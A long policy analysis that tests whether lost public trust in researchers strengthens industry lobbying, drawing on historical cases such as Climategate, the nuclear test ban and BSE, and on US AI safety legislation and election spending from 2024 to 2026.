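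The US Senate was then considering limits on greenhouse gases. The House had already passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. If the emails had given lobbyists an opportunity to block the bill, its chances of becoming law should have fallen after November. The dates below come mainly from *Estimating the Cost of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets and Lobbying Records* (Meng, 2013).

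| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June 2009 | The House passes the bill, and its prospects start to decline shortly afterwards |
| 4 November 2009 | Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator, joins the effort to pass a Senate version |
| November 2009 | The emails become public |
| December 2009 | Climate talks in Copenhagen end without a binding agreement |
| January 2010 | The Republican Scott Brown wins a Senate seat, and the Democrats lose their filibuster-proof majority |
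| 23 April 2010 | Graham withdraws his support |
| 22 July 2010 | The Senate drops the bill |

The emails can't explain a decline that began months before anyone had read them, though they may have made it worse.

*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) compared national surveys from 2008 and 2010 and found significant declines in Americans' trust in scientists and belief in climate change. The share who trusted scientists on the subject fell from 83% to 74%, according to DeSmog's *New Poll Results Reveal The Impact of Decades-Long Climate Confusion Campaign* (2010). DeSmog is a campaigning website, but the figures come from the survey.

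The working-paper version of *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* reported that the loss of trust in scientists was mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. Americans in general still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. Trust in the mainstream news media's coverage of climate change fell more than trust in scientists did, from 47% to 36%.

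The emails may not have caused all of this. Unemployment was rising, an angry debate over healthcare had pushed the climate out of the news, and trust in other institutions was falling too.

The fall may also have been temporary or limited to certain questions. *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that 72% of Americans in 2006 and 74% in 2020 had at least moderate trust in what scientists said about the environment. These figures don't rule out a dip in between. But in June 2010, only about a third of Americans remembered hearing of the emails, and 71% of those people couldn't recall any details, so only about one American in ten remembered anything specific. Only 9% said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted.

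The change could still have affected the Senate. After Brown's victory, Democrats needed at least one Republican vote, and trust had fallen most among conservatives. A Republican senator who had considered supporting the bill would have had more to fear from his own voters. Neither set of surveys tested whether this influenced any senator.

### How much lobbying hurt the climate bill

Lobbying probably reduced the bill's chances. *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy* (Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode, 2019) estimates by how much, and Gabbatiss (2019) explains their method in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation ‘cost society $60bn’, study finds*.

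They first had to work out which companies the bill would have hurt, without relying on what the companies said. They used an online betting market where people could buy a contract that paid out if a US emissions trading scheme became law by the end of 2010. The contract's price showed how likely traders thought this was.

Suppose a company's shares rose by 1% because the chance of a law fell by 10 percentage points. If the chance fell from 100% to zero, the shares would rise by about 10%, so investors expected the law to cost the company about 10% of its value. The real calculation used many days of prices and accounted for other stock market movements.

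Companies that expected to gain or lose more from the bill spent more on lobbying. Meng and Rode put this relationship into a model in which companies spend money to raise or lower a law's chance of passing. They concluded that lobbying reduced the bill's chance from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. An earlier estimate put the global cost of the bill's failure at $467 billion, and they attributed 13% of this, about $60 billion, to lobbying.

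The companies that expected to lose from the bill had more influence than those that expected to gain, even though the expected winners spent more. General Electric was among the big spenders that stood to gain, while Ford, Walmart and Marathon Oil stood to lose. Meng and Rode suggest that the losers may have been better at organising, gathering information or lobbying on related issues, but they didn't have the data to test this.

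The 13-point figure depends on the model being roughly right. The model leaves out private companies and advocacy groups, but listed companies accounted for about 86% of the spending on lobbying over the bill. McMahon points out in *The Lobbying Against One Bill Cost All Of Us $60 Billion* that Meng and Rode can't be certain how other events affected the bill, including the BP oil spill and the death of Senator Edward Kennedy. Even without any lobbying, their model gave the bill a 45% chance of failing.

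Their result supports the claim that lobbyists can change a major safety decision. It doesn't show that distrust of scientists helped them, because the model doesn't include trust. Evidence for that would have to show that the same spending bought more influence after the emails came out than before.

After the bill failed, President Obama turned to the Environmental Protection Agency to regulate emissions, which already had legal powers over dangerous pollutants. An agency with its own scientists and an existing law to enforce can act without new votes in Congress, though a later president can reverse what it does.

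### Scientists on both sides of the nuclear test ban

Scientists began to warn in the 1950s that fallout from nuclear tests was endangering people's health. In 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition for a test ban signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The physicist Edward Teller, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, replied that the danger from fallout was slight, that the United States needed to keep testing and that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing underground.

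The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. At the Senate hearings, Teller opposed the treaty and Herbert York supported it. Both had directed the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, so senators couldn't choose between them by comparing credentials.

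One history of the debate describes this as a defeat for the scientists who wanted a ban. On this account, they relied on their scientific expertise, which became a weakness when equally qualified scientists disagreed with them. The dispute weakened both the ban and the public's image of scientists as objective. It also suited officials who wanted to keep nuclear weapons, because scientists found they had to accept nuclear deterrence to have any influence. A reader of Leicht's AI policy newsletter quoted this history because the debate seemed similar to the one over AI.

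The Senate nevertheless approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. Military leaders had supported it on conditions that included a vigorous programme of underground tests, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty restricted testing despite the scientists' disagreement, but it left weapons laboratories with plenty of work.

The main rival explanation for the treaty's limits is that the two governments couldn't agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven visits a year to check suspicious underground events, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. Fear after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 may also have done more than any scientist to produce a treaty. If these explanations are right, trust in experts had little to do with the treaty's success or its weakness.

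The case is therefore weak evidence that lost credibility caused a weaker treaty, and better evidence that opponents of a rule can benefit from having their own experts even if the public doesn't distrust science in general. Teller spoke for people whose work a complete ban would have stopped, though he wasn't a corporate lobbyist.

### British beef

British vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", in 1986. It destroys the brains of cattle, and nobody knew whether people could catch it by eating beef. In 1989, a group of scientists advising the government concluded that the risk to humans was remote, but that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong.

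Ministers repeated the reassurance much more often than the warning. In 1990, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beef burger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. In March 1996, the government announced that ten people had developed a new form of a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. This form of the disease has killed 178 people in Britain.

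A public inquiry reported in 2000 that the government hadn't lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But officials had been so anxious to avoid panic that they reassured people too much, and the public felt betrayed when the truth came out.

Farmers and meat companies mostly lost influence over food safety, so lost trust does not always strengthen lobbyists. The government kept older cattle out of the food supply, and the European Union banned exports of British beef. In 2000 Britain created the Food Standards Agency, which took over food safety from the agriculture ministry. The ministry had been responsible for both helping farmers and protecting consumers, and critics thought this conflict had made it too slow to act.

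The new agency had other causes besides BSE. An outbreak of *E. coli* food poisoning in Scotland killed about 20 people in 1996 and 1997. Before Tony Blair became prime minister in May 1997, he had asked a nutrition scientist, Philip James, to design a food agency. The Labour Party had no past reassurances about beef to defend, so reform was easier for Blair than it would have been for the ministers he replaced.

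The beef scandal is weaker evidence against the lobbying argument than it first appears. People had stopped believing reassurances, as they had with genetically modified food and Germany's nuclear power stations, whereas many AI researchers give warnings. The scandal also had visible victims and a ministry to blame, and without those, distrust might not have led to any new institution.

### Research that reached Brazilian mayors

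None of these histories isolates the effect of researchers' advice on political decisions. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) tested this effect directly in *How Research Affects Policy*, using two experiments in Brazil, where mayors have considerable power over local policy.

In the first, 764 local officials, mostly mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then get the results of a real study by giving up tickets in a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Most officials moved their estimates towards the findings and gave more weight to larger studies. About a quarter didn't change their estimates.

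The second experiment involved 1,818 mayors at a national convention. Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came. Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited phoned the local governments 15 to 24 months later.

In the comparison group, 32% of local governments used reminders. Attending the session raised this share by about 10 percentage points (standard error 5.3), so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 21 points. Averaged over all invited mayors, including those who did not attend, the increase was about 4 points.

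Mayors who couldn't run for re-election were as likely to attend as first-term mayors, and only slightly less likely to adopt the letters. This suggests that research can change policy without pressure from voters, which counts against the view that researchers' influence depends on the public's trust.

But the researchers had chosen an easy policy. Reminder letters are cheap and bring in money, and no powerful industry opposes them. A respected local organisation ran the session with researchers from famous universities, so the mayors had good reasons to trust what they heard. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

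The experiment shows that trusted research can influence a decision, but it does not show that distrusted research would fail to influence one. A better test of the lobbying argument would give every mayor the same findings, vary who presented them, and have an industry representative argue against the findings in half of the sessions.

### Donations to groups that regulators trust

Companies may be able to pay some independent groups instead of waiting for them to lose credibility. In the main study of "Hall of Mirrors", Bertrand and colleagues looked for this by matching donations from large companies' charitable foundations to the comments that American companies and non-profits sent to federal regulators between 2003 and 2016.

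A non-profit was 76% more likely to comment on the same proposed rule as a company if the company had given it money in the preceding year. The donor's and recipient's comments also used more similar language than other pairs of comments on the same rule. This was true even when Bertrand and colleagues compared the same two organisations at different times, so a long-standing similarity between them couldn't explain it. Donations made *after* the comments were not associated with similar wording.

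The regulators' published explanations of their final rules were also slightly more similar to a company's comments (by 0.16 standard deviations) if a group it had recently funded had commented too. Agencies that usually name commenters cited these companies 33% more often. But an explanation can discuss a company's argument without accepting it, and Bertrand and colleagues didn't measure changes in the legal text of the rules. They also couldn't see every private meeting or phone call, although accounting for lobbying spending didn't change the result.

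The pattern could mean that non-profits change their position to please donors, or that companies find non-profits that already agree with them and pay for them to speak up. Even the second practice can mislead a regulator who doesn't know about the money. She may hear from five charities that agree with a company and not realise that ten others disagree but couldn't afford to write.

At least one case looks like the first kind. The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the electricity company Florida Power and Light. In 2014, while the company was trying to weaken the state's energy-efficiency goals, the branch sent regulators comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. The regulators cited these comments when they ruled in favour of the utilities and cut the goals by 90%. The director later said the branch had to support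 the utilities' position if it wanted the money.

Political giving of this kind may be common. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues estimated in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020) that 6.3% of donations by large American companies' foundations may be politically motivated. That would be 2.5 times what the companies gave through political action committees.

The tactic depends on regulators trusting the non-profits. When Monsanto was defending its weedkiller Roundup, one of its executives wrote that the key would be "keeping Monsanto in the background" so that the information stayed credible. If regulators distrusted every non-profit, lobbyists would gain little by paying one, so high trust in independent experts can also strengthen lobbyists.

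Research groups may be harder to influence than other non-profits. In the study, they were more likely than average to comment on rules, but donations had less effect on whether they did. The difference in effect was at best marginally significant, so it gives little reason to trust a university laboratory that takes a developer's money.

### Which links the cases support

The last link, that safety decisions can change when an industry's advice carries more weight, has the best support. The clearest evidence is Meng and Rode's estimate. There is also fair evidence that researchers' advice can affect policy when officials trust it, since Brazilian mayors acted on what they learned.

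The cases give much less support to the middle step of the argument, that companies take researchers' place when researchers lose public trust. Tobacco companies used trusted scientists, and the climate bill was already struggling before the emails appeared. Supporters of a test ban lost some of their authority but still got a treaty. After BSE, distrust helped move responsibility for food safety away from the ministry closest to farmers.

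It may be more accurate to say that companies gain when officials can't tell which experts are independent, or which of two qualified experts is right. This can happen even if overall trust in experts doesn't fall. Greater public trust in researchers therefore wouldn't necessarily weaken lobbyists, because people might also place more trust in the researchers whom companies pay.

The problem could be worse with AI than it was in these cases. By 1964, doctors had years of data on the deaths of smokers. The AI harms that researchers fear most haven't happened, and some specialists sincerely doubt that they will, so a developer that wants to delay a rule may not have to pay anyone to create uncertainty. Uncertainty is also a better argument against a rule on AI than it was against a warning on cigarettes.

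Outsiders could also study smoking and climate change more easily than they can study AI. An epidemiologist could compare smokers with non-smokers without Philip Morris's permission, and a climate scientist can measure carbon dioxide without an oil company's help. An evaluator can't test an unreleased AI model unless its developer gives her access. The nuclear test ban is closer to AI in this respect, because many of the leading experts worked on weapons. But the US government paid for the weapons laboratories and had a right to their secrets, whereas the leading AI developers are private companies.

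If a developer found a serious danger in its own tests and kept quiet, outside researchers might not know about it, and the public's trust in them would make no difference. It took lawsuits and whistleblowers to reveal what the tobacco companies knew. Reporting rules like those Hiscott proposes could bring such evidence out much sooner, as long as someone outside the company can check that the reports are complete.

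## Who shaped AI safety laws from 2024 to 2026

California's legislature passed reporting rules of this kind in 2024, with outside auditors to check compliance, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. The US Senate then voted 99 to 1 to reject a ban on states enforcing such laws, which several large technology companies had wanted. Newsom signed a milder bill a year after his veto. Each of the four views about distrust can explain some of these results, but none easily explains all of them.

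### Scientists on both sides of SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than $100 million of computing power to train. Developers could be liable if such a model produced "critical harms", such as cyberattacks or the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024).

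AI researchers gave Newsom contradictory advice, so people who trusted them as a group had no clear guidance on the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading developers urged Newsom to sign it. Andrew Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor who feared that it would hurt academic research and open models. Li had also founded World Labs, a start-up, with money from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was one of the bill's loudest opponents.

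Most developers were against the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Google and Meta expressed disapproval, according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Anthropic asked for changes instead, and Wiener amended the bill substantially in August:

| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a board of nine |
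| Civil penalties | Possible before any harm occurred | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" of safety | "Reasonable care" |
| Safety plans and audit reports | Sent to the regulator | Published, with some redactions |
| Rules for auditors | Optional guidance | Binding, with penalties for auditors who knowingly mislead |

These details come from Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Calvin worked for a group that supported the bill, so he had reason to present the changes as sensible compromises. The limit on penalties was a real concession to developers, but the binding rules for auditors made the bill stricter.

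Anthropic didn't get everything it wanted, as IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* notes, but it got enough to support California's AI safety bill cautiously. It still worried that the state could impose binding requirements on private auditors, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024).

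The Senate passed the original bill by 32 votes to 1. It passed the amended version by 30 to 9, according to Bustamante, who followed the bill for a European legal bulletin. Opposition grew even though the amended version required less of developers in several ways, which suggests that the campaign against the bill had some effect.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom said he agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and said this could give people "a false sense of security" if a smaller model proved just as dangerous. He also said the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings, and he wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science".

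Newsom also wrote in his veto message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's supporters used almost the same figure to argue that the veto set back AI safety worldwide. Newsom may have vetoed the bill because he feared the companies would leave, but he was unlikely to give that reason in his message.

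Developers who opposed the bill got their way, as the lobbying argument predicts. But nothing in the veto message suggests that Newsom distrusted researchers. According to California Compute, he asked a group of researchers that included Li and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, to advise him on what to do next. The researchers' disagreement more likely left him free to choose, much as a similar disagreement did for senators during the nuclear test ban debate.

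It is also unclear how much the public wanted the bill. Supporters and opponents each commissioned polls, described the bill in their own terms and got opposite results. Hollywood actors campaigned to have it signed, so it had more publicity than most state bills, but many voters may still not have known what was in it.

### What California passed instead

In a June 2025 report, Newsom's advisers recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect reports of accidents, and that outsiders check developers' claims. Wiener rewrote another of his bills, SB 53, to follow much of this advice, and Newsom signed it that September.

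SB 53 requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and refrain from punishing employees who raise concerns about such risks. It doesn't make them liable for harm in the way SB 1047 would have. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, which came to at least $10 million for any model the bill covered.

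An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required annual outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. Researchers therefore got many of the disclosures they had asked for, but the law does not require anyone independent to check them.

Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked California to count developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The law doesn't go that far, but it lets the state accept some federal reporting rules in place of its own.

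Public trust in AI scientists can hardly explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, since it barely changed between February 2024 and February 2025. The differences between the bills are a simpler explanation. SB 53 placed a much lighter burden on developers, and Newsom could say that his own experts had recommended it.

The case also partly supports the critics of deference. A law that relies on developers' own reports suits a company like Anthropic, which had already published a safety policy. But the law exempts smaller companies, so it is a poor example of a rule that badly hurts start-ups.

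### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Eight large technology companies, including Google's parent company, Meta and OpenAI, spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of that year, according to Minkin, of the campaign group Issue One. They also lobbied on many other subjects, but she says the industry heavily backed the ban. Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it.

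The Senate removed the ban on 1 July. Many people who studied AI safety had wanted this result, but many people with different concerns helped bring it about. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to losing their powers. Child-safety groups also opposed the ban, as did musicians who wanted protection against AI copies of their voices. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated a weaker version but then opposed it, and almost every senator followed her.

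The ban's 99-to-1 defeat counts against the view that large companies usually get the policies they pay for. But it is only weak evidence that distrust leads to stricter rules, because the vote created no new rule and most people were probably not following one clause in a bill of several hundred pages. The governors and attorneys general also had an obvious reason to oppose the ban, whatever they or their voters thought of AI researchers.

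Supporters of a ban soon tried again. In November 2025, an organisation linked to the super PAC Leading the Future announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a single federal law that would override state ones, according to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett's *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). Republican leaders also considered adding a ban to the annual defence bill but couldn't get enough support.

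President Trump then signed an executive order in December that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, which could discourage states from passing them. Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year* calls the order a "moratorium on AI regulation". This is too strong, because a president can't repeal a state's law by himself.

Amba Kak, of the AI Now Institute, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that the industry had badly lost its fight to stop state laws but that little else had changed. She thought the companies still had a good quarter, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος. Federal officials were mostly deciding matters one company at a time. In June, for example, they halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns without setting a rule for all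 developers.

Kak attributes the lack of firm rules to lobbying. That may be right, but Congress also fails to pass laws on many subjects where nobody spends much on lobbying.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. It required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*. Hinton and Bengio also supported this bill.

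Leading the Future called New York's AI safety law an example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the AI race. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that OpenAI preferred that only the federal government regulate AI, whereas Anthropic supported state laws like New York's.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language based on SB 53. The final version dropped the prohibition on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. But it gave developers only 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and created a state office to oversee developers.

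The industry therefore failed to prevent a law but got much of what it wanted in the law's content. This fits Culpepper's account of quiet politics, since a governor's negotiations over amendments get much less attention than a vote. The outcome would fit the lobbying argument only if Hochul had stopped believing the researchers, and there is no sign that she had.

### Who checks the developers

None of these laws requires regular outside audits, although Newsom's advisers had recommended independent checks. Two other California bills, both introduced in 2025, tried to deal with this in different ways.

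SB 813 would let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm. This could encourage companies to accept outside checks voluntarily. But a developer that chooses its own certifier would have a reason to pick a lenient one, and a lenient certifier would attract more customers.

AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors, set standards for their conduct and let people report misconduct. These rules would make it easier to tell a real audit from one done to please the client, but they wouldn't require developers to be audited.

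A developer might reasonably support SB 813 for its legal protection, and a researcher might support it because some outside testing is better than none. So a company's support for a bill isn't proof that the bill is weak. It is more useful to ask who chooses the auditor, who pays and what happens if the auditor finds a problem.

In September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip company Nvidia reached a voluntary agreement at the White House that included internal controls, supervision by company boards and external audits. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), but no court can enforce it.

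In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, the public was watching AI more closely than at any time since 2024. The government still accepted promises instead of setting strict rules, which suggests that public distrust does not reliably produce such rules.

The promises do include outside audits, which California had dropped from SB 53 a year earlier, so public pressure may have had some effect. The promises may also have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can take action against companies that deceive consumers. Infobae reports that the FTC had already demanded information from Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy. But developers could use the agreement to argue that a law is no longer necessary.

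### What developers spend on federal lobbying

Companies have to report their federal lobbying spending every quarter. The figures below come from those reports, as collected by Issue One, including in its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026), and by Fortune (2026), Axios in *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) and PYMNTS in *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

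| Company | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | about $13.1 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | about $9.4 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $2.2 million |

From July to September 2026, Anthropic spent another $2.1 million and OpenAI $1.5 million, a record for each company. This brought Anthropic's spending in the first nine months of the year to about $5.6 million, 80% more than in all of 2025.

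These totals don't show how much the companies spent fighting safety rules, because Meta and Google also lobby about child safety, competition and privacy. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for the second quarter lists about two dozen bills and topics, including export controls, military AI and the effect of AI on jobs, but doesn't show which bills the company supported. More lobbying by developers doesn't always mean more lobbying against safety rules, since Anthropic spent more than OpenAI while asking for stricter ones.

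The amounts are small for companies of this size, but a few million dollars pays for many meetings. More than 3,500 people, a quarter of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on AI in 2025, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, though not all of them worked for developers.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that declared lobbying spending doesn't show that any decision changed. For example, the companies lobbied heavily in the first half of 2025 and lost a vote 99 to 1.

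### Rival political committees

Developers and their investors put far more money into the 2026 elections than Anthropic and OpenAI spent on lobbying. Most of it went through two networks, which wanted different things:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | A single national framework instead of separate state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Main known funders | OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Joe Lonsdale | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
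| Reported spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates for Congress elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

The spending and results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own spending figure. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided when the article appeared.

Leading the Future has a committee for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. It said in a press release that it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework" (Leading the Future, 2025). Because Congress had passed no such framework, overriding state laws first would have left developers with fewer rules, though a later national framework could be strict.

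OpenAI says the network is independent of the company, although its global policy chief reportedly helped come up with the idea. Meta set up its own committees to support AI-friendly candidates in state elections and promised tens of millions of dollars.

Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Anthropic gave the non-profit at the centre of the Public First network $20 million in February 2026 and had given a total of $40 million by September, half of what the non-profit had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. But Anthropic told Transformer that the first $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections (*Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*).

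Neither Anthropic nor Public First mentioned this restriction while newspapers were reporting that the money would pay for election advertisements. Transformer suggests that the misunderstanding helped Public First, because politicians thought they could count on a rich ally. Some of the network's other donors remain anonymous, which is awkward for people who want developers to be more open.

The AI industry was therefore paying both sides, which is a problem for lobbying arguments that treat developers as one group with one message. It also gives critics such as Sacks more reason to ask what Anthropic expects to gain. Anthropic said it was responding to the "vast resources" that had gone to groups that opposed AI safeguards, according to Birnbaum's *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety*.

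### How the races ended

Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, when Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary in Manhattan. The network spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so money can't be the whole explanation for his loss.

The victory cost the winning side future donations. Many of OpenAI's employees were angry about the attack on Bores, and Brockman abandoned a plan to give another $25 million. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the main super PAC, later said he wouldn't give again. OpenAI's staff influenced Brockman's donations more than any poll did, which is consistent with the view that employees matter because they are hard to replace.

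In the November midterms, Leading the Future won 41 of its 48 races, but it had mostly backed candidates who were expected to win. It did worse in close races. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points, where it spent more than $4.1 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham.

Public First helped elect Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law. Both can now vote on federal rules, but two of the House's 435 members can't pass a bill by themselves.

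It is unclear whether voters punished the AI industry's candidates. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes the election result as a warning to politicians who side with the industry. But Democrats did well almost everywhere, including in races where AI money played little part, and Graham might have lost anyway. Several successful Democrats campaigned against data centres, so their wins don't necessarily show support for safety tests.

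The two networks did little to test voters' opinions either. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes an analysis by The Intercept, which found that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries and that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. The Intercept thought they had held back once they saw how unpopular AI was. That would be a good example of public anger having an effect before a vote, but the networks may also have thought their money had more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates.

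Campaign spending didn't guarantee a politician's support. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, but after he became Florida's governor-elect, he supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. Still, the network doesn't need the support of every politician it backs, because 41 U.S. senators are enough to block a bill.

### Attacks on critics and OpenAI's subpoenas

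A Leading the Future advertisement claimed that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", a cryptocurrency exchange founder imprisoned for fraud. Popular Information says this was inaccurate. Some of Bores's donors were associated with effective altruism, and Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest.

The advertisement attacked people's motives, a tactic that worked well in Barnes and colleagues' experiments. Many safety researchers have similar links to effective altruism, so the same accusation could be used against them. But nobody can tell how many votes Bores lost because of the advertisement, or whether anyone trusted researchers less after seeing it.

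OpenAI's critics have also accused it of trying to intimidate them. In 2025 Elon Musk was suing the company over its plan to become more like an ordinary business. OpenAI's lawyers sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised the company. One was Encode, a small group that supported SB 53.

Nathan Calvin, by then Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home during dinner with a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, which was still before the legislature. Calvin thought OpenAI was using Musk's lawsuit as an excuse to frighten the bill's supporters.

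OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, so it was normal to ask who was paying for it and whether it was working with Musk. Encode denied that Musk had funded it. For the lawsuit, OpenAI could fairly ask whether Musk was secretly paying its critics, but it is harder to see why it needed messages about a state safety bill. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't look good.

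The subpoenas didn't stop SB 53, but they may have had less visible effects. Answering one takes time and lawyers, so a non-profit with three employees may decide not to criticise a company that has more of both. If so, a developer could weaken its critics without changing what the public thinks of them.

### How the four views compare with the record

The table gives a rough prediction for each view and compares it with what happened. The judgements are debatable, especially for views that never included a precise prediction.

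| Outcome | Distrust helps lobbyists | Distrust leads to stricter rules | Deference to researchers is a mistake | Trust has little effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | Developers win when people doubt researchers | A suspicious public gets strict rules | Rules that researchers want mostly suit large developers | Money, access and salience decide |
| **SB 1047 vetoed** | Partly: most developers won, but researchers were divided, not distrusted | No | No: most large developers opposed it | Yes |
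| **SB 53 signed** | Partly: developers avoided audits and liability | Partly: a new rule, but a mild one | Partly: it suited Anthropic, but spared small companies | Yes |
| **Federal ban removed** | No | Partly: states kept their powers | No: several large companies wanted the ban | Partly: money lost to state officials |
| **RAISE Act signed, but weakened** | Partly: developers won concessions | Partly: a new rule, but a weaker one | Partly: Anthropic supported state rules, but OpenAI didn't | Yes |
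| **White House accord** | Partly: no binding rule, but no sign that distrust of researchers caused this | No, unless a law follows | Partly: large developers could use it to avoid a law | Yes |
| **November midterms** | No: supporters of safety rules gained seats | Partly: voters were wary of AI, but Democrats won for many reasons | Partly: Anthropic funded candidates who wanted rules | Partly: salience helped some candidates, but money often failed |

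The last view appears to explain the results best, but this is partly because it can explain a win by the better-funded side as the effect of money and a loss as the effect of salience. Since it could account for either result, its success is only weak evidence that it is right.

The lobbying argument is weakest on its most specific claim, that developers got weaker rules because people had stopped trusting researchers. Developers often did get weaker rules, but there is no good evidence in any of these cases that distrust was the reason. There is also no proof that distrust played no part. Nobody measured how much Newsom, Hochul or the senators trusted researchers before each decision, or whether that trust had changed.

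Six outcomes would be too few to settle the matter even with those measurements. If each view's predictions of whether developers would win were coin flips, any one view would have about an 11% chance of getting at least five of the six right. If the four views' predictions were also independent of each other, there would be a 37% chance that at least one view did this well by luck.

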